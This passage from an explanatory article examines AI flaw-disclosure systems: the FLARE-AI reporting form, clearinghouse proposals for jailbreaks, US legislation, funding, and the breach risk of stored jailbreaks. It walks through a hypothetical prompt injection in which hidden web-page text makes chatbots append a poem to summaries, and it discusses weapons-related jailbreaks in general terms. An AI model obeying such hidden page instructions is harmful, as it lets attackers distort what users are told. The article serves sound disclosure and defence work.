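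Some sessions were user studies in which security researchers used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team then fixed. But Longpre and colleagues don't state how long the reports took or whether a company could act on them more easily, and they leave the effect on reporting rates and on how reports are handled to future research. The studies are therefore decent evidence that the form improved, but not that it will get more flaws repaired. Another limitation is that most of the organisations consulted were North American or European.

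### A poem about turnips

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make two companies' chatbots end their summaries of the page with a poem about turnips. The poem is harmless, but a criminal might be able to use the same weakness to change the summary itself. She tests 20 pages on each chatbot and gets the poem 18 times from one and 11 times from the other.

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. In the first, she answers three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves sexual images of children, and the other two determine what kind of report she is making:

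| | Someone could misuse the flaw | Nobody is likely to misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| It has already caused harm | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| It has not caused harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The turnips haven't harmed anyone, but someone could misuse the flaw, so her report counts as a vulnerability report. In the second step, she selects the two chatbots and can add her email address.

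Next, she chooses the types of harm the flaw could cause, describes what happened and explains how to reproduce it. Because of her earlier answer about misuse, she also sees fields about a possible attacker, such as what access they would need. She rates the severity separately for one person and for society, since a slightly distorted summary might matter little to one reader but a lot if millions saw it. The site suggests relevant company policies, and she can add her test results and say when she hopes to publish.

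In the eighth step, she downloads a machine-readable report, with each answer labelled so that other software can recognise it. A company's system could use those labels to send the report to its security team without anyone retyping it. The site also preselects suitable recipients, in this case perhaps both companies, CERT/CC and a public database of AI vulnerabilities. She can remove any of them, or choose none and send the file herself. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

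In the full design, developers would receive all the technical details, and incident databases would receive only the public information. But FLARE-AI doesn't control what the recipients do next. One company might repair the flaw and announce it while the other's chatbot is still vulnerable. If CERT/CC took the case, its staff could bring both companies into the same discussion, as they did with seven vendors in 2025.

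The routing also depends on the researcher knowing which companies a flaw affects. Longpre and colleagues illustrate their format with a sample report on the 2024 attack that extracted part of OpenAI's models. The sample lists only OpenAI, although Google also had to change its interface. It also says the flaw had already caused harm, although the researchers had tested it with OpenAI's permission. A real report with those answers would probably have gone only to OpenAI, and in the wrong category.

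### Material that is illegal to possess

If a researcher answers yes to the question about sexual images of children, real or synthetic, the site stops the ordinary report and directs her to specialist authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

Child-safety experts had recommended sending the evidence to a body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and filing a separate report, without any of the material, through FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues chose to block these reports from FLARE-AI entirely. That is safer, but the developer may not learn that its model has the flaw unless the body that receives the evidence passes the warning on.

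They describe no similar check for weapons information. A researcher could attach a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen to an ordinary report and send it to dozens of recipients, few of which would need the instructions. One extra question could prompt her to leave them out and offer to send them only to the affected developer.

### Who has agreed to receive reports

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped develop FLARE-AI, as did CERT/CC, MITRE and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues write that several contributing organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. But on launch day, Zhu and colleagues described the site as a demo that delivered reports to only "a few organizations", which they did not name.

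The clearest case is CERT/CC, whose VINCE platform is connected to FLARE-AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC staff and a separate AI security team at the university will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers. The turnip flaw might qualify for one, but a report about a biased model probably wouldn't.

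Helping to design the form doesn't commit an AI company to answering the reports it receives. The team doesn't appear to have published usage figures since the launch, so it's unclear whether FLARE-AI has led to any fixes.

### When reporting becomes too easy

In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that FLARE-AI could be useful, but that schemes like it can attract a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Such schemes also need the backing of credible, authoritative organisations.

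Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reported that by August 2026 the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was getting about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from nine. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same bugs. Duplicate reports of jailbreaks would be harder to spot than duplicate reports of software bugs, because small changes in wording can make one technique look like many. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team about this and suggested using software that recognises reports with similar meanings.

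Sending each report to more organisations multiplies the work of checking it. Suppose researchers file 100 reports a month, each goes to 12 organisations, and each organisation spends an hour checking it, for a total of 1,200 hours. If a clearinghouse spent an hour on each report and forwarded only the best 20, the total would fall to 340 hours, even if all 12 organisations checked those 20 again.

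### What a clearinghouse would do

In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would do this checking and much more. If a researcher had a jailbreak that worked on three companies' models, the clearinghouse would verify her identity, then grade the jailbreak on a scale that all the leading developers had helped to write. Outside specialists would judge whether the models' answers were dangerous.

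The clearinghouse would then notify all three companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a repair. It could also help the companies share their defences, for example by storing examples for training their filters. After the embargo, the researcher could publish under her own name and collect a bounty funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would publish figures for each model on how many jailbreaks people had found, how serious they were and how long the repairs took.

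Barton-Cooper and Gleave modelled the clearinghouse on CERT/CC. Mozilla's 0DIN is probably the closest existing AI service, since it takes reports about many companies' models, pays the finders and contacts the vendors. But it doesn't have the leading developers' agreement to a common scale or embargo.

They acknowledge overlapping proposals from others, including SecureBio, Guidelight and CNAS. The CNAS plan would put government agencies in charge. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities that could receive both mandatory and voluntary reports.

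Congress is considering a milder version. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a House bill introduced on 18 June, would have NIST set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would also have NIST create a national database or adapt an existing one. NIST could let a university or research institution run the database, a role that might suit CERT/CC. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, according to Knight, and the bill's definition of a flaw is almost the same as the group's.

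| Task | FLARE-AI | Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting reports | From anyone, with optional contact details | From people who have proved their identity | Voluntary, with details left to NIST |
| Judging severity | The reporter gives an estimate | Independent grading | NIST would support work on ways to measure it |
| Setting an embargo | No, but the reporter can state her plans | Yes | NIST would help develop norms |
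| Paying finders | No | Yes, with the companies' money | No |
| Informing the public | No publication of its own | Figures for each model | A national database |

### Who would pay?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to fund the bounties, but they don't say who would pay the staff. Testing jailbreaks on several models and hiring biologists to assess the answers would be expensive. If the companies covered those costs too, they'd be paying the body that grades their failures. They could at least commit the money several years in advance, so that none could withdraw it after a bad grade.

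Other organisations have found different sources of income, with their own drawbacks. 0DIN sells access to nearly 500 tests based on jailbreaks that it hasn't yet made public, according to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*. The tests give businesses early warning, but a customer that runs one on its own chatbot can presumably read the prompt in its records, so every sale weakens the embargo a little.

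The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused harm, is looking for sponsors among companies that sell compliance services. In *Funding the AIID*, it offers them early access to its data and direct input into its development. These terms may be acceptable for a database of news reports, but they would be unsuitable for a collection of working jailbreaks.

A bounty platform could run the clearinghouse as a business. HackerOne supports a central disclosure hub, as Cohen and Sherrets explain, and it already has the software and thousands of researchers. But it earns money from the companies whose flaws it would grade, including Anthropic.

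Public money would avoid most of these conflicts, but the amended House bill doesn't authorise any for the database. CERT/CC already has the role and the experience, but Moussouris has warned that it can't afford enough analysts for Gold Eagle's software bugs alone.

### Who could hold dangerous reports?

A clearinghouse for weapons-related jailbreaks would need secure systems and staff who could recognise a correct answer. It would also need the trust of competing companies and of researchers who may not trust those companies.

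Biosecurity offers a partial precedent. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences, and a weakness in one program often exists in others. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* describes a consortium, founded in 2024, that works to coordinate the response to these weaknesses. Its members also maintain a shared definition of which sequences are dangerous, much as AI developers would need a shared scale for jailbreaks. But rival AI companies have more to lose commercially when someone exposes a flaw.

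The clearinghouse could also limit who sees what. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts test results by who may see them, warns that even a general finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific exploitable weakness. A clearinghouse could likewise leave a flaw out of its public figures until the company had repaired it.

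Checking every reporter's identity would help keep criminals out, but it would also deter honest researchers who fear losing their accounts or being sued. Only three of the 12 existing systems allow anonymity, and FLARE-AI's optional contact details are one of its better features. The clearinghouse could accept an anonymous description of any flaw and require identification only from people who wanted a bounty or access to other dangerous material.

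### What would make companies act?

None of these proposals would by itself force a company to repair a jailbreak. FLARE-AI relies on companies choosing to respond, and the House bill is entirely voluntary. Another bill from June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Officials might then pressure a company to fix a flaw, but the reporting requirement would not oblige it to do so.

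The clearinghouse's strongest tool would probably be its published figures, since it could hardly threaten to release a method for getting help with a biological weapon. It could report, for example, that one company usually took 12 days to block a serious jailbreak and another took 140. Customers and insurers could use that comparison, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that regulators could base mandatory repair times on the clearinghouse.

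Counts of jailbreaks would be less reliable. If researchers reported 30 for one company's model and three for another's, the second model might have better safeguards, or its developer might ban more of the people who test it. Publishing the counts without that context could penalize the company that was more open to researchers.

A dated warning from the clearinghouse would also be harder to dismiss in a negligence case than a researcher's own email. This gives member companies a reason to respond quickly, but it may also discourage companies from joining unless a law requires it or their largest customers insist.

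### One store of jailbreaks

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but each recipient still has a copy. If each of 12 recipients had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²).

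A clearinghouse that warned only the affected companies would leave fewer copies of each report in circulation. But it would have to store the reports while it graded them and waited for fixes, so a single breach could expose unfixed jailbreaks for every major model. The examples shared for training filters would be especially attractive to a thief because they would be organised and tested.

Some of these stores already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's members share repositories of jailbreaks, 0DIN has its unpublished tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic hold the results of their bounties. The clearinghouse could easily become the largest target, though it wouldn't be the first. It could limit the damage from a theft by keeping each technique separate from the harmful answers it produced and deleting the answers once a specialist had graded them. A thief might then get a jailbreak, which the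 companies could still block, but not ready-made weapons instructions.
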